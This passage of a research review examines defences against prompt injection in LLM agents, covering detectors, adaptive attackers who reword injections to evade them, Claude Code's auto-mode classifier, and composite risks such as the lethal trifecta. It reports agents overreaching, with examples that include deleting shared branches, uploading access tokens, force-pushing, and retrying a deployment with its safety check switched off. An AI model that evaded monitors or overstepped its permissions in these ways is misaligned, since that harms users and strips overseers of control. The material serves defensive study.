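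Even crude keyword rules had the same weakness, catching only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test data but flagging 23% of the difficult harmless prompts. Security vocabulary alone evidently causes some of the false alarms.

More training on harmless lookalikes nearly eliminated false positives on prompts that the researchers had written in a similar style, but the rate on prompts from public collections stayed far above 10%. Shire and Kim did not test whether training examples closer to the public prompts would lower that rate.

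A change of subject can make a detector miss attacks or block harmless text. One of the detectors caught at least 99% of attacks in medical, legal and financial language but only 43.5% of those phrased in terms of computer code. It also blocked about 25% of harmless legal texts, although this figure varied widely between training runs. Format also matters. When Shire and Kim put difficult harmless prompts into new formats, including one that resembles the software tool output agents read all the time, their best detector blocked 81% of them.

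Shire and Kim deliberately chose difficult prompts, so their rates don't estimate how often a guardrail would block harmless text in an ordinary office. The rates might be closer to theirs for an agent that reads vulnerability reports for a security team. The benchmark used only static attacks, so it also doesn't test what happens when someone tries to beat the detector.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

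Biswas tried a simple version of this, using a language model to reword 91 injections so that the detectors would give them lower scores. The miss rate of the larger Prompt-Guard-2 model rose from 59% to 99%. But the share of attacks that worked on the target model also fell, from 38.5% to 15.4%.

About 15% of the reworded attacks got past this detector and worked. In Biswas's larger set of original injections, 23% did both against the same detector and target. Rewording for evasion alone seems to have reduced the attacker's success. This is some evidence against the strongest form of the third premise, because some of the features that trigger a guardrail also make an injection effective. An attacker who also checks whether the agent obeys can look for wording that evades the detector and still works.

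He and colleagues tested attackers of that kind on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. They protected a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with several existing defences and recorded, for each defence, the share of tasks taken over by the most successful attack. Averaged across the defences, that share was 21.7% with static attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B it rose by a smaller 11.5 percentage points. Earlier studies of adaptive attacks found similar failures in a range of defences.

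The two averages are not directly comparable. The static test used 420 cases, while the adaptive test used 40 because each one needs a long, resource-intensive search. For the adaptive test, the researchers chose cases in which the undefended model was already vulnerable. An adaptive attacker also gets many tries at each case, which alone raises the chance of success. Some of the increase could therefore have appeared even if the defences had worked equally well in both tests.

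Both tests included the undefended model, so comparing each defence with it is fairer. The next table gives average attack success rates on Qwen3-4B over five static and six adaptive attacks, and how much each defence reduced them relative to no defence. PIGuard and PromptGuard are classifiers. MELON compares the agent's behaviour with a hidden second run, and MetaSecAlign trains the model to resist injections. Sandwiching places untrusted text between reminders from the operator.

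| Defence | Success of static attacks | Reduction | Success of adaptive attacks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | – | 32.1% | – |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 90% | 33.8% | None |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 69% | 27.9% | 13% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 88% | 20.8% | 35% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 89% | 12.5% | 61% |
| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 49% | 16.3% | 49% |

PIGuard stopped nine-tenths of the static attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it gave no measurable protection against adaptive ones. The choice of cases can't easily explain this, since the undefended model faced the same 40. MetaSecAlign kept about two-thirds of its benefit against adaptive attacks. Sandwiching, which doesn't involve recognising attacks, was much weaker against static attacks but lost none of its benefit against adaptive ones. Small differences between rows mean little with so few cases, but a team using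 only the static results would have ranked PIGuard first among these five defences, even though it came last against adaptive attacks.

The classifiers can also keep an agent from finishing its task, because they discard the whole document when they flag it, including any information the user needs. Under static attack, the agent with PIGuard finished 34% of its users' tasks, compared with 44% for the agent with no defence.

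### Training on more attacks

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on a larger collection of attacks can produce a weaker defence. Its four authors also wrote the study of adaptive attacks above, and both papers use AgentDojo and Qwen3-4B, so they are not independent evidence.

Researchers ran two automated attack tools against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks and kept every injection that worked, 7,132 from PISmith and 4,282 from RL-Hammer. They trained one copy of the model on each collection by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, then attacked both copies with three methods that neither had seen. At worst, attackers took over 19 of 40 tasks with the copy trained on PISmith's injections and 11 of 40 with the copy trained on RL-Hammer's. Zorz (2026) notes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers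 picked these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on the unprotected model.

This is weak evidence that extra attacks do harm. The researchers repeated the comparison with a second training method and with Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's collection did worse in two of the three additional comparisons and better in one, each time by no more than two tasks. For Llama, the two collections were also nearly the same size. Even the gap between 19 and 11 is only borderline statistically significant.

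The evidence that variety helps is stronger. He and colleagues built a third attack tool that earns an extra reward when it succeeds with a technique it has not used before. For Qwen3-4B, its 8,299 attacks were the largest of the three collections. Training on its attacks gave the best defence in all four comparisons, with one to eight of the 40 tasks hijacked. Size did no harm here, but the collections differ in more than variety, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to variety.

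The researchers attribute the weaker results to the two older tools mostly repeating a few techniques in new words. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording or word choice, which can increase without any new technique. To check this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe the technique behind each attack, then rate from 0 to 1 how well the techniques collected so far explained a separate set of attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's rating levelled off at about 0.2 and PISmith's also stopped improving early, while the new tool's reached about 0.6. The researchers have not compared the ratings with human judgements, and they don't claim that repetition is the only cause.

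Training on a narrow set of attacks can make a model less vulnerable on average but more vulnerable to some kinds of attack. In their earlier study, He and colleagues added generated attacks, most of which followed two templates, to Qwen3-4B's training data. The average success rate of five unseen kinds of static attack fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one of the five rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

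*AutoPI* describes a similar problem at Anthropic, where training early versions of a model to recognise injections in tool results made them more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes in. It also cites research on jailbreaks in which more varied training improved resistance to unseen attacks with the same amount of training data. According to the paper, Google DeepMind now rewards its automated attacker for finding different techniques instead of new wordings. This suggests that the number of attacks a vendor has collected is a poor guide to how well its guardrail will handle a new one. The number of distinct techniques would be a better guide, but researchers have no agreed way to count them.

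### Checking actions against the user's task

An attacker who rewords an injection still can't change what the user asked for. In both papers, He and colleagues therefore train the agent's own model to reason, before it acts, about whether the latest material is meant to redirect it and whether its planned action serves the user's request. They call the two versions of this defence RETA and PIPETTE.

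RETA and PIPETTE did well against attackers who adapt. No adaptive attack on RETA succeeded in more than 7.5% of cases, or three out of 40. PIPETTE kept the success rate between 0% and 10% on three models. The most vulnerable of these was OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, where the stronger of two adaptive attacks succeeded on 37 of 40 tasks before the training and four afterwards. The agents also remained useful after training. Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks with PIPETTE, compared with 62% before.

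These results are evidence that training on past attacks can protect an agent from new ones. It is less clear how much the reasoning checks contributed. He and colleagues tested RETA's components separately against one strong adaptive attack, which succeeded in 50% of cases against a model trained only on static attacks. Training on a varied set of generated attacks instead reduced this to 17.5%, and adding the reasoning checks and a revised reward reduced it to 7.5%. Varied training data made the bigger difference when the components were added in this order.

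The checks also rely on a model that has just read the attacker's text. In some of RETA's failures, the model wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out. In other cases, it refused to use outside information that the user's task required. Even a perfect reasoner would find some requests hard to check. If a user asks an agent to deal with everything in an inbox, the agent can't tell from that request which emailed instructions it should follow. Limits on what the agent can do still apply when an attack goes unrecognised.

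The attackers could also have been stronger. Against PIPETTE, they had about 250 tries per task and used a small language model to write the injections, with no guidance specific to this defence. He and colleagues accept that attackers with a larger budget might succeed more often. With only 40 tasks, the four successes are compatible with a true rate above 20%. The same team designed the defences and ran the tests, so a trial by outside attackers would be valuable.

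### Apollo Research's retest of Claude Code

In a two-week project, Apollo Research, an outside tester, examined the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on a separate set that Anthropic never had access to. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to the 7% that Anthropic reports.

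Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to the separate set, so the improvement must extend beyond the attacks that Apollo shared. This may be partly because Anthropic mainly gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Someone who plants text in a web page usually can't change these facts, so the classifier depends a little less on features that the attacker controls.

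But the attacks in both sets came from the same tester and the same project. The retest therefore resembles the usual test in Fomin's study, where training and test data share their sources, and Fomin's classifiers did much worse on data from other sources. Anthropic also doesn't report that Apollo revised its attacks to beat the strengthened classifier. The retest is good evidence of a lower miss rate on the kind of attacks Apollo writes, but a different tester, or Apollo with time to adapt, might still find a much higher miss rate.

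## Limits enforced on what an agent can do

A limit on an agent's actions can stop an attack that neither a guardrail nor a person has detected. For example, a guardrail may fail to distinguish a fraudster's invoice from a real supplier's, and the agent may then try to pay it. If the payment software sends money only to accounts on an approved list, the transfer to the fraudster's account will still fail.

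Databases went through a similar change, as Narisetty and colleagues point out. In an SQL injection attack, text that someone types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers solved this by fixing each command's structure before inserting the user's text, rather than by getting better at spotting malicious text. The database could then no longer treat the user's text as part of the command. Natural language has no grammar that would allow the same separation inside a model. The alternative is to have separate software, which security engineers call a reference monitor, check the agent's tool calls before they take effect. The monitor has to check every call, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify.

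### What each limit guarantees

| Limit | Guarantee | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent can't use tools, files or accounts it has no right to | The rights are no wider than the task needs, and the agent can't gain more |
| Sandbox | Code the agent runs can't reach anything outside | The isolation has no holes, and nobody has opened one for convenience |
| Fixed policy rules | No tool call that breaks a rule takes effect | The rules cover every dangerous call, and unusual wording doesn't get past them |
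| Tracking of untrusted data | Text from an untrusted source can't trigger a sensitive action | The labels are correct at the start and stay attached as the agent works |
| Output filter | Listed text never reaches the recipient | The forbidden content has a fixed form, and all output goes through the filter |

A team can test some of these assumptions before the agent starts. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) restricted coding agents with ordinary Linux controls. At the strictest setting, the agent had no administrator rights, could write only to a few folders and could reach only 205 approved web domains plus its model provider. Any program it started had the same limits. Before each run, automated probes attempted the forbidden operations and some workarounds, and the run went ahead only if every limit held. The agent could still read files, so the setting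 protected the system against tampering but did not keep secrets from the agent.

How well fixed rules work depends on how closely they examine each tool call. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested four monitors against 33 working attack variants. A monitor that checked only which tool the agent was calling let 27 through. Simple checks on the call's details, such as an email's recipient, reduced this to 18, and more careful checks reduced it to six. The strictest monitor, which allowed only what the user's current task required and restricted where confidential data could go, let one through.

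Tracking systems label data by where it came from. CaMeL, a research system that does this, also records who may read each piece of data and checks the labels when the agent calls a tool. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the injections it was designed to stop succeeded, but it used about 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process).

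The labels can be wrong from the start because these systems generally trust what the user types. If a user pastes in an attacker's text, that text gets the user's authority. The CaMeL paper also demonstrates two indirect ways to leak information past the system. The basic approach fails for some tasks, such as adding meetings from incoming emails to a calendar, because the user wants untrusted text to trigger an action.

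### An output filter against a persistent attacker

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared nine configurations of a chatbot whose hidden instructions contained three secrets, including an access token. An automated attacker sent ten prompts per round and used the replies to adapt its next prompts. The attacker and the chatbot both ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off.

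The output filter was ordinary application code that blocked any reply containing text from the hidden instructions. Only two configurations leaked nothing, the filter alone and the filter combined with all the other defences. Five other defences, each used alone, leaked most or all of the protected text within 300 rounds. Input screening failed first, after 39 rounds, and placing security rules at both ends of the instructions lasted longest, at 277. That defence had leaked only a fragment of the instructions after 25 rounds, so a short test would have made it look strong.

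Deep and colleagues then ran each of the two successful configurations three more times, with 5,000 attacks per run, and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. That figure may be the total for each configuration, since all six runs would make 30,000.

This result is limited evidence that the filter works, because the test counted a leak only if a reply contained a secret, the chatbot's name or at least seven consecutive words of the instructions. The filter looked for the same kind of exact match, so it was very likely to score well. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring would miss a secret that the model had reworded or encoded. They don't report how many ordinary replies the filter blocked, and a filter that blocked every reply would also have scored perfectly.

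The headline result also understates how well the other defences worked together. With every defence except the filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The worst leak scored 0.10, and one complete secret scores 0.30, so none of the 23 revealed a whole secret word for word. The study comes mainly from Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing. It tested what a chatbot reveals, not what an agent does.

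The filter still has an advantage where someone can specify the forbidden output exactly. An access token is a single string that code can look for however the attacker phrased the request, but a company's merger plans can be described in endless ways, so no list of strings would cover them. Likewise, software can exactly enforce a ban on transfers above $10,000, but not a ban on unwise payments. For secrets, Deep and colleagues also recommend an even simpler limit, which is to keep them out of the model's instructions so that it has none to reveal.

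### Policy enforcement with a compromised model

In November 2026, Aljumaily and colleagues compared guardrails with fixed rules on 13 agent tasks. Their main comparison is a simulation. The tools, monitors and attacks are working code, but formulas replace the language model and determine how often it follows an injected instruction. In the worst case, the model is fully compromised, meaning it always follows the attacker's instructions and tries every available attack.

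Each harmful action has a severity score that depends on the tool, from 3 for writing a file to 10 for sending out confidential data. The harm score is the severity of the worst action in an episode, averaged over all episodes. The table gives the results for a compromised model, counting scores of 8 or more as severe.

| Defence | Attack success | Episodes with a severe action | Mean harm (out of 10) |
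|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| Marked untrusted text and a detector | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| List of allowed tools | 92% | 62% | 7.08 |
| Careful checks on each call's details | 62% | 8% | 2.92 |
| Permissions limited to the current task | 23.1% | 0% | 0.69 |

When an agent's permissions are limited to its task, the remaining attacks use only actions that those permissions allow. For example, an attacker can get the agent to put a false statement in a report the user asked for. The last row is consistent with three of the 13 tasks succeeding at severity 3, since 3 ÷ 13 is 23.1% and the total severity of 9 divided by 13 is 0.69.

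The low harm score therefore depends on treating the three attacks as minor file-writing incidents. In a plant, a false pressure report could be as dangerous as changing a control setting, which scores 9. If all three scored 9, mean harm would be 2.08, and 23.1% of episodes, rather than none, would contain a severe action.

The simulated rules also exactly matched the list of actions that the scoring treated as authorised, which helps explain their good results. Aljumaily and colleagues tested the effect of missing rules. Mean harm rose from 0.69 to 1.62 when each rule had an 80% chance of being present, and to 3.21 when the chance was 60%.

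A smaller experiment with two real models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, supports the main result. Each model ran 156 episodes under the strictest monitor. The smaller model attempted the attacker's action in 64% of its episodes, but the attack succeeded in only two. The larger model attempted it in 84%, and the attack succeeded in 12. All 14 successes involved the same task, a false pressure report. If the episodes were spread evenly over the 13 tasks, the larger model wrote the false report in all 12 of its episodes on that task.

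Guardrails did better with the real models than the simulation had assumed. On the larger model, marking untrusted text and adding a detector outperformed the monitor, stopping every attack while the agent still completed all its ordinary tasks. But these attacks were static, and the same guardrails might do much worse against an attacker who adapts. Combining the guardrails with the monitor stopped every attack on both models. This is a reason to use a guardrail in addition to good rules, since it may catch harmful content in an action that the rules allow.

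### Auto mode, where the rules can't be exact

Fixed rules require someone to decide in advance what the agent may do, and users of coding agents rarely spell this out. Deleting a branch, a separate line of work in a code repository, may be what one user wants but a serious loss for another. Claude Code's auto mode therefore leaves many of these decisions to a classifier. According to documentation quoted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), the classifier's purpose is to decide whether an action matches the user's request.

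Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that fixed rules handle the easy cases. Read-only tools can run freely, and so can edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. Auto mode also suspends broad permissions that the user granted earlier, such as permission to run any shell command.

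The classifier works in two stages. A language model, instructed to block when in doubt, first gives a quick yes or no. If it flags the action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Withholding the explanations prevents the agent from talking the classifier into approving something, and withholding the results keeps instructions planted in a web page from reaching the classifier directly. But without the results, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier may not be able to tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

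Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Error | Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed | 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out missed | 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode far less disruptive but lets more dangerous actions through. In the earlier example of a million actions, adding it reduces the number of harmless actions blocked from about 85,000 to 4,000 and raises the number of dangerous actions missed from about seven to 17, which is about 8,000 fewer wrong blocks for each additional miss.

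The 17% is also very uncertain. It is based on nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they don't include overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but treated the user's consent to something loosely related as permission. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. The user never agreed to lose that history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

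By August, Anthropic had made some of the limits stricter. The classifier is no longer allowed to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. Loose consent is therefore no longer a problem for that kind of action, but the classifier still has to recognise that the data is leaving. Auto mode outperformed human reviewers in Anthropic's tests, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

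### Overreach without an attacker

Claude itself took the 52 overreaching actions during ordinary work by Anthropic's staff. The company's incident log includes three incidents that even perfect protection against prompt injection would not have prevented. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches on a shared server, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change a production database.

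*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents overreach on 500 harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that also contained the only copy of some passwords. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of cases in Claude Code with its approval checks off, but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source agent framework that asks before continuing. Averaged over three models, OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, 74.8% against 69.9%, but the researchers excluded its runs that timed out, which may make its results look better than they were.

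These rates don't measure how often agents overreach in everyday use, because the researchers built every scenario around a tempting mistake. The same applies to *SNARE* (2026), in which agents took unauthorised actions on about one in five harmless tasks. Human checking also suggests that about a quarter of the runs Qu and colleagues counted as overreach were false alarms, nearly all in one type of scenario.

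Unclear requests seem to cause much of the overreach. When Qu and colleagues removed a statement of what the user had authorised from a separate set of 76 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6's overreach rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8%. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) also reports that agents act on the wrong target or go too far when instructions are incomplete.

Automatic approval has the same difficulty. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the approval classifiers of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. The classifiers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond what the benchmark allowed. But 132 of these 143 actions broke only rules that were not in the request or in anything the agent had read. In one case, the user had asked the agent to delete old files but had not said to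 leave other people's files alone.

When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the classifiers approved between 8% and 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. Agents that restarted the tasks with these rules proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. Larger models helped much less. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared to reduce Claude Code's misses from ten to one out of 24, but only because it refused to answer at the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block.

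Even with the rules stated, the classifiers made more mistakes when they could not see tool results. In a common test procedure, they missed 60% of forbidden job cancellations because the command contained only a job number. They missed 4% when they could also read the earlier tool results, which showed who owned the job. Anthropic's design hides tool results to keep injected text away from the classifier, so an operator may have to choose between fewer ownership mistakes and more protection against attackers. Software that looks up the owner in a trusted database could avoid this choice.

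The samples are small, and the added rules came from the benchmark's own answers, so they were always complete. Real users would have to think of the rules themselves. When they can state a rule with that much precision, fixed permissions could often enforce it without a classifier.

### Harm inside the limits, and limits that are too tight

Hard limits would remove the problem only if they blocked every harmful action and allowed every useful one. The false pressure report fails the first condition because the agent has to be able to write the report. A stricter check on the file name or folder can't detect an incorrect pressure, though a person or a separate sensor reading might reveal it. Narisetty and colleagues add that limits on actions don't address misleading summaries either, since the harm comes from what the user does after reading them. Two permitted actions that are harmless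 separately can also cause harm in combination.

Overreach is similar. An agent with permission to delete its user's old branches is also permitted to delete one that the user still needs. The operator could withhold that permission, but then the agent couldn't do the cleanup the user asked for.

Davidovich and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model and agent software on 89 coding tasks, with and without restrictions. Under the strictest setting, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and running costs rose by 16% to 167% across all 12 combinations. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the restrictions prohibited.

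The other 82 tasks were still possible, but average success on them fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Most of this loss came from removing administrator rights, which alone reduced success to 66.9%. Adding the limits on folders and websites, along with stricter controls on gaining privileges, lowered success by another 1.8 points. A team in a similar position might therefore be able to add the network limits with little further loss of success. The researchers didn't tell the agents about the restrictions in advance, so explaining them might recover some of the lost success. They also didn't measure how much safer the restrictions made the agents.

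Other protections can reduce an agent's usefulness just as much. Narisetty and colleagues added Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of privileges, to a small open model. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%. An attack written to get around Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time, although the researchers accept that the attack may have been weak. *AgentDyn* (2026) found that, on more open-ended tasks, most of the defences it added to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, stopped nearly all attacks but made the agent much less useful.

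The restricted agents in Davidovich and colleagues' study rarely gave up early. On two tasks that the researchers examined closely, the agent nearly always looked for another way to proceed, such as building a blocked tool from its source code, and the median cost roughly tripled. This persistence is useful when all the remaining options are safe. In one of Anthropic's incidents, however, a deployment failed a safety check and the agent retried it with the check switched off.

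## Risks that come from combining capabilities

Most limits on an agent apply to one tool or action at a time, so they can miss risks that come from combining tools or actions. For example, an agent that can both read private files and post to the web could leak those files.

A composite risk arises only from the combination, so it is different from two separate risks added together. Suppose an agent that edits files destroys $300 worth of work a month by mistake, and another that posts to the web makes errors that cost $200 a month. A single agent that did both jobs would cost about $500 a month in mistakes of these kinds. If it also sometimes posted confidential files, that loss would come on top:

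total risk = risk of A alone + risk of B alone + composite risk of A with B

A team that tests each capability separately will measure the first two terms but miss the third, the composite risk. The team can remove that risk entirely by taking away either web access or the confidential files, whichever it needs less. However, taking away web access would not reduce the $300 of destroyed work.

### The lethal trifecta

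The best-known composite risk for LLM agents arises when one agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Willison (2025) warns against this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An attacker can use prompt injection to make such an agent fetch the private data and send it out.

An email agent shows what each capability contributes to the risk. The versions below adapt an example from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025).

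| Capabilities | Version of the email agent | What an attacker's email can do |
|---|---|---|
| Private data and untrusted content | Reads the whole inbox, including strangers' emails, but can't send anything | Distort a summary, but not get private emails out |
| Private data and external communication | Reads and sends emails, but sees only those from trusted senders | Nothing, because the agent never sees it |
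| Untrusted content and external communication | Reads and answers strangers' emails, but has no access to the user's inbox | Make the agent send spam, but not steal private emails |
| All three | Reads the whole inbox and sends emails | Make the agent forward private emails to the attacker |

The versions with two capabilities resist data theft only if the third is really absent. Willison points out that an agent can leak data by loading a web image or showing the user a link to click, so removing the tool that sends emails may not be enough. A trusted sender can also forward a stranger's text without noticing what is in it.

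One tool can supply all three parts of the trifecta, so counting tools is a poor way to look for it. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a code-sharing site. It could read reports that anyone could file, access private code and publish proposed changes. According to *ASTELD* (2026), which draws on an analysis by Microsoft, the assistant OpenClaw has all three capabilities by design. It can also edit its own memory files, so an attack on it can survive a restart.

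By June 2025, researchers had demonstrated this kind of data theft on more than a dozen commercial products. Vendors usually responded by blocking their products from sending data out, which works because the theft requires all three capabilities. People who combine tools from different sources have no vendor to do this for them, so Willison advises them to avoid combining the three capabilities.

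Willison also wrote that an attacker could "easily" trick an agent with all three capabilities, which is less true of the newest models because they resist most single attempts. But an attacker can try many times, and one success would still do the most damage with an agent that has all three.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's rule extends the trifecta to other kinds of harm. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

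- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a booking. An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, with a person approving its actions or some other reliable check. An agent's properties can change during a session. For instance, it might browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

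The rule covers some agents that the trifecta leaves out. For example, an attacker's text might make an agent wipe a production database. The agent could do this without external communication, one of Willison's three capabilities, but it would have all three of Meta's properties.

A harder case is an agent that reads untrusted input and can change records but sees no private data. Suppose a clinic's agent updates the phone numbers on the clinic's website using corrections sent in by the public. It doesn't have the trifecta, since everything it handles is public. It also seems to satisfy the Rule of Two, because it has only the first and last properties. Yet an attacker could replace the clinic's number with another one, and patients who called it might give their medical details to a fraudster.

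In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objected to Meta's rule because its diagram had marked the combination of untrusted input and changing state as "safe". Willison argued that this combination could do harm even without access to private data or systems. Meta's post says that an injection against its own example of this pair would have "no meaningful impact", but the example is an agent in a test environment, where there is little to damage.

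The clinic could make the rule cover this case by classifying its website as a sensitive system, because the agent would then have all three properties and need supervision. But the clinic would have to foresee the harm to classify the website correctly, and the rule is meant to help people who haven't foreseen it. Meta accepts that satisfying the rule isn't enough for security, and that the rule doesn't address agents' own mistakes or less serious results of prompt injection. The rule is best used as a minimum, with "sensitive" read broadly enough to include any record that other people rely on.

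### Why safe parts don't make a safe whole

The trifecta is an instance of a more general problem. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their combination is not. In Spera's model, rules define which capabilities together produce which others. To find what an agent can reach, we start with its capabilities and apply the rules until nothing new appears. The agent is safe if the result contains nothing forbidden.

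The smallest case has three elements: reading private files (*a*), posting to the web (*b*) and publishing the private files (*f*), which is forbidden. The only rule is that *a* and *b* together produce *f*.

- Starting from *a*, the agent reaches only *a*, which is safe.
- Starting from *b*, it reaches only *b*, which is safe.
- Starting from *a* and *b*, it reaches *a*, *b* and *f*, which is unsafe.

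This is why certifying each component separately can't certify the whole system. A second system could have the same *a* and *b* but no rule connecting them, perhaps because the files and the web tool are on separate machines. Only the second system is safe, but tests of *a* alone and *b* alone would give the same results in both, however thorough the tests were, so no way of combining those results could tell the two systems apart.

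The problem arises only if at least one rule needs two capabilities at once. If every rule needed only one, one of the combination's parts could reach alone anything that the combination could reach. Rules with several conditions are common in ordinary work. Spera found at least one step that depended on several conditions at once in 42.6% of the multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks, although these steps weren't harmful.

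If a set of capabilities is safe, every smaller set taken from it is safe too. A team can therefore remove a tool from an approved agent without checking the combination again, but adding a tool requires a new check.

Spera concedes that the mathematics isn't new, and that security researchers have studied attacks that combine permissions for decades. But Spera goes too far in claiming that better component design can't fix the problem. A file tool that can only open published documents would be safe alongside any web tool, because it doesn't provide *a*. The theorem supports the narrower claim that testing a system's parts separately can't show that the whole system is safe. The model also depends on someone listing the rules and the forbidden results, and it will miss any combination that nobody thought of.

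### How common risky combinations are

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often safe components become unsafe when combined, which Spera's proof doesn't show. It studied ClawHub, a public registry of add-ons for OpenClaw called skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that give an agent new capabilities. An agent with several skills can usually use all of them in the same session.

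The SkillReact system searched 1,520 skills for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over a network, and then looked for ten forbidden combinations. It found that 869 skills contained a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 counted as individually safe only in the sense that they matched none of the ten. These 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and SkillReact flagged 47,075 of them (22.25%).

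Most flags were false alarms. SkillReact relied on keywords, so it could list a skill as having network access because the skill's documentation mentioned networks. A human auditor checked 200 matches between a pair of skills and a forbidden pattern, 20 for each pattern. After weighting for how common each pattern was, Wang and colleagues estimate that 18.2% of the matches were real risks, with a 95% interval of 11% to 27%. The most common pattern, reading files and sending data out, was a real risk in only two of the 20 cases checked.

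One pair can match several patterns, so 18.2% is a share of matches, not of pairs. If the same share applies to pairs, about 4% of all pairs are risky. Risky pairs can still add up, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of skills. Someone who installed ten of these skills at random would have 45 pairs, of which about ten would be flagged and about two would be real risks. People don't choose skills at random, so the true number could be higher or lower.

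The audit has weaknesses too. The auditor saw the verdicts of two language models before giving a verdict. In all 159 cases where the models agreed with each other, the auditor gave the same verdict. The models may have been right every time, or they may have influenced the auditor. The audit also covered only flagged pairs, so it doesn't show how many risky pairs SkillReact missed.

Wang and colleagues did not examine larger combinations. The same 651 skills would form about 45.8 million triples, over 200 times the number of pairs and too many to audit by hand. But an operator only has to check the skills it has installed, and software can merge their capabilities and compare the result with the forbidden patterns in less than a millisecond.

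### From possible harm to actual harm

A pair of skills can make harm possible without making it likely. Wang and colleagues asked six models from Chinese developers to download and run a program, varying only the skills described to the models. They ran 18 trials for each arrangement of skills.

| Skills installed | Trials in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| One skill from the risky pair | 11 or 12, depending on the skill |
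| An unrelated pair | 12 |
| The risky pair | 11 |

Compliance was highest with no skills, so the risky pair didn't make these models more likely to comply. An agent's combination of skills determines which actions are possible, but whether it complied depended much more on the choice of model. In a separate test with tools available, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued commands to download and run the program in all nine trials, while Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight and refused once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time.

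However, the comparison in the table tested whether models would follow an explicit request. The models had no tools and only wrote replies, so a model with no skills could agree to the request but couldn't carry it out. The experiment also can't show whether a combination leads to harm when nobody requests it, which is what a user who installs two harmless skills would want to know.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues tested this more directly in *Runaway Reaction* (October 2026). From 4,000 public skills, they chose 560 pairs whose functions could combine to cause a particular harm, such as leaked passwords. They then gave an agent an ordinary task that didn't mention the harm. The unmodified pairs caused it in 17.0% of trials, compared with 3.1% for pairs chosen at random. About 98% of the chosen skills had passed each of three security scanners when checked individually.

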